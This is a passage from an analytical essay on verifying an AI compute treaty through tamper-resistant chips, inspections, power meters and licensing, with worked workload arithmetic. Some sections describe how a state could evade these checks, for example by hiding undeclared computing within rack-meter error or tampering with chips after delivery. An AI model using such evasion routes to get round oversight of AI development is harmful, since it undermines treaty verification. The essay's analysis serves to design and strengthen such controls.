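| 99.9% | 500 | A quarter as many |

For example, a routine check might find a repair order that explains why a chip has stopped reporting. Hardware fingerprints like those Tee and Happel tested could help confirm that the chip returned from repair is the same one that was sent, but not that nobody had altered it.

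The 5 per cent figure may be too low. At the failure rates in the cluster studies described earlier, 10 million chips would have about 1.7 to 2.3 million interruptions a year, so the example assumes that roughly three quarters of these interruptions have an obvious cause. If 2 million interruptions needed checking, the routine checks would have to close 99.9 per cent of them just to match the system without automation.

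If chips were more reliable and the rate of unexplained events fell from 5 to 2.5 per cent, routine checks would need to close only 99.2 per cent of them. Cheating would also be harder to hide. Aarne and Petrie note that a government can plausibly claim to have lost chips only if some chips really do go missing, so fewer innocent losses would make a false claim less plausible.

A high closing rate doesn't prove that the checks are good. Suppose a state has altered 50,000 chips for a forbidden training run, and each causes one of the 500,000 events. Checks that close 99.9 per cent of events leave only 500 open, so they must have wrongly closed at least 49,500 cases of tampering. Good checks should leave more cases open in a year with more cheating. A treaty body that set its staff a target for closing events would encourage them to close cases wrongly.

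The cases may also take different amounts of time. Suppose that reviewing a training run takes 20 working days, a tampering case takes 5, and each routine check takes a person five minutes. Reviewing the runs would take 40,000 working days a year. If the same time went to routine checks and tampering cases instead, the checks would take about 5,200 days and the rest would be enough for nearly 7,000 tampering cases, so automation would break even at a closing rate of 98.6 per cent. But if each tampering case needed a laboratory examination and took 40 days, the break-even rate would be 99.8 per cent.

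### Grouping events by site

Inspectors could group several events into one file. Suppose the 10 million chips are at 100 sites with 100,000 chips each, and inspectors review each site's open events together every three months. With 99 per cent of events closed, the remaining 5,000 would fill 400 files of about 12 events each. With 99.9 per cent closed, the remaining 500 would fill about 285 files, because some sites would have no open events in a given quarter.

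Grouping therefore makes the closing rate matter much less. It also makes common causes easier to see. If a site reports 12 open events and 10 involve the same faulty batch of coolant pumps, one explanation may cover all 10. A cheat could exploit this by altering a few chips next to the faulty pumps, so inspectors would still need to examine a random sample from the group.

The training runs could also go into quarterly files. If the 2,000 runs took place at the same 100 sites, they would fill 400 files with five runs each. At a closing rate of 99 per cent, both systems would then have 400 files, and which one took more work would depend on whether 12 device events were harder to settle than five training runs.

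Small sites reduce the benefit. Suppose only 80 sites have 100,000 chips each, and the other 2 million chips are spread over 2,000 sites with 1,000 each. If 99 per cent of events were closed, the large sites would produce 320 files a year and the small ones about 940. The small sites would therefore produce three quarters of the files with a fifth of the chips. Most of their files would contain a single event, so inspectors would have no pattern to help them explain it.

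### Is an altered device easier to judge than a forbidden run?

In most cases, judging whether a device has been tampered with should be easier than judging whether a training run broke the rules. Both sides can agree in advance what an intact device looks like, and inspectors can compare thousands of devices with the same design. They don't need to know what the owner was computing or why. Judging a training run may involve secret code, unfamiliar methods and disagreements about what makes a model dangerous.

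The advantage is smaller under a simple compute cap, because the question about the training run is then also mainly a matter of counting. Baker and colleagues describe a way to check a declared run without locks. The developer saves intermediate versions of the model, and trusted chips repeat random segments of the training to test whether the results approximately match. Researchers haven't completely solved the problem of developers faking the records, but inspectors who doubt the first result can repeat the test on another segment.

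Examining a device closely may destroy it, and some attacks leave no evidence. Even clear evidence of tampering does not show what the cheat did next. Inspectors who find 500 altered chips know that the protection failed, but they may still have to look for a forbidden model.

So the device question is much easier when the treaty's rules are vague, but only somewhat easier when they are simple. Since chips can enforce only simple rules, automation can be used only where it saves the least judgement. It could still save a lot of time, because a chip can count every operation in every run, while inspectors could rerun only a few segments.

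### Could a state that beats the chips also beat the investigators?

With automated enforcement, the chips themselves would block most clumsy attempts to cheat. Investigators would therefore mainly face successful cheating by states with skilled engineers and good secrecy, which are also better at misleading inspectors.

Suppose 1 per cent of 1,000 attempts to get round the chips succeed, and investigators catch 90 per cent of cheats in general. If they catch the same share of the ten who got round the chips, one gets away. If those ten are so capable that investigators catch only 30 per cent of them, seven get away. Multiplying the two failure rates as if they were independent would then understate the number who get away by a factor of seven.

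Still, people with the skill to fool a chip might not be able to keep it secret, since any of those involved might talk. One of Baker and colleagues' interviewees, who had worked in hardware manufacturing, said that changing an existing chip's design normally leaves a paper trail and needs several layers of approval, so many people at the company would know. These safeguards help against sabotage at a foreign factory, but they would help much less against a government laboratory that tampered with chips after delivery, using a small, carefully chosen staff.

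A state that evades one check can also expose itself to another. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites. It may have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, whose employees could report the project. Building underground would avoid those companies but would probably cost more and require more accomplices than an ordinary building.

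The investigation is therefore most useful when it relies on evidence that the suspected state doesn't control. A state that has bypassed the safeguards on its chips may also be able to falsify the repair records, camera recordings and power readings if they all pass through its government. It would have a harder time changing a foreign supplier's sales records or another country's intelligence.

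### Monitors outside the chip

External sensors, such as the power meters described earlier, can provide separate evidence, but each one is another device that can fail or that someone can tamper with. With one sensor per chip, the treaty in the example would need 10 million sensors. If they produced unexplained events at the same 5 per cent rate as the chips, they would add 500,000 events to check each year. With one sensor per rack of 72 chips, the treaty would need only about 139,000 sensors, which would add about 7,000 events a year at the same rate.

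Fewer sensors give less precise readings. If each chip uses 1,000 watts, a rack of 72 uses 72 kilowatts. A 3 per cent measurement error is then about 2 kilowatts, as much as two chips use, so a rack meter couldn't show whether one silent chip was secretly working. An owner who hid two chips' worth of work in every rack of a 100,000-chip site would gain the use of nearly 3,000 chips. Inspectors could detect this by adding up the readings from all 1,400 racks, since random errors would largely cancel out, but they would miss it if all the meters read slightly low.

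Baker and colleagues think external monitors suit a treaty that can tolerate a small share of computing going undeclared. They expect a treaty to have that tolerance mainly in its early years, because better algorithms and larger stocks of chips will make the same share more dangerous over time. The monitors could therefore reduce disputes while designers work on better chips.

### Redundant parts

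Redundancy makes dangerous failures rarer but harmless ones more common. In one of Aarne and Petrie's designs, two rival blocs each make a guarantee processor, and the device locks if the processors' outputs differ. A hidden weakness in one processor would then not be enough to free the chip from its restrictions. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the cost of the security parts might rise from 5 to 10 per cent, which they don't think would make the idea unworkable.

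But a fault in either processor would then stop the device. If each processor had a 1 per cent chance of a fault in a year, about 200,000 of the 10 million devices would lock by accident, compared with 100,000 with one processor each. Most of these cases would be easy to judge, since a laboratory could test both processors and find the faulty one. Having more lockouts that are mostly easy to judge is a good trade for a treaty body, but less so for the owner of a locked cluster. The three-processor design described earlier would keep most of these devices running.

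Aarne and Petrie also suggest that each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give each a strong reason to make them hard to open. But this could cause a new kind of dispute. If American-made enclosures raised hundreds of alarms at a Chinese data centre, China could blame poor workmanship and the United States could suspect tampering. Aarne and Petrie don't think the blocs could exchange guarantee processors in the same way, because one bloc could hide a flaw in them that let it restrict the other's chips.

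### Fewer sites

A treaty could concentrate on the data centres that train the most powerful models, which would give inspectors fewer places to visit and larger groups of events to compare. In a scheme Aarne and Petrie describe, these data centres would provide verifiable records of nearly all their large jobs, and observers would try to match every publicly available model to a recorded training run. If every model had a match, none of them would have come from a secret run.

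This wouldn't rule out a secret model that its developer never released. Aarne and Petrie argue that companies are less likely to spend huge sums on a model they can't sell, particularly if training costs keep rising. The argument is weaker for a government that wants a model for its own military, or for a company that uses its best model for its own research.

Another option, which Aarne and Petrie suggest, is to let a protected device run anything if it can confirm that it belongs to a small enough cluster with a slow enough network connection. Inspectors could then ignore most events at the 2,000 small sites in the example, which would remove up to three quarters of the files. They would still have to watch for chips that falsely reported belonging to a small cluster.

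### Verification without enforcement

Much of the saving in routine work comes from automatic counting, which doesn't require the chip to block anything. If a chip produces a trustworthy signed statement that a run stayed under the cap, nobody needs to review that run by hand. A verification agreement could avoid most of the 2,000 reviews too, and would avoid the disputes about chips that wrongly block permitted work.

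It would also give governments less power over one another's computers. Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, because a hostile party could abuse them. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would protect the computers' owners but bring back the problem of vetoes.

Baker and colleagues describe a compromise in which a small, known set of the owner's own chips would issue operating licences for all the others, and the verifier would monitor every message to and from that set. The verifier couldn't refuse a licence, but it would know how many the owner had issued. If a state had declared a million chips and its licensing chips issued licences for 1,050,000 chips in a week, the verifier would know that the state had 50,000 chips to explain. The owner might worry that someone would sabotage the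 licensing chips and stop all its computing, so Baker and colleagues suggest storing backups at highly secure sites.

Under this arrangement, the count would include a hidden cluster of protected chips even if nobody knew where it was. But the owner could keep licensing the extra chips while diplomats argued about them, perhaps long enough to finish the 58-day training run from the earlier examples.
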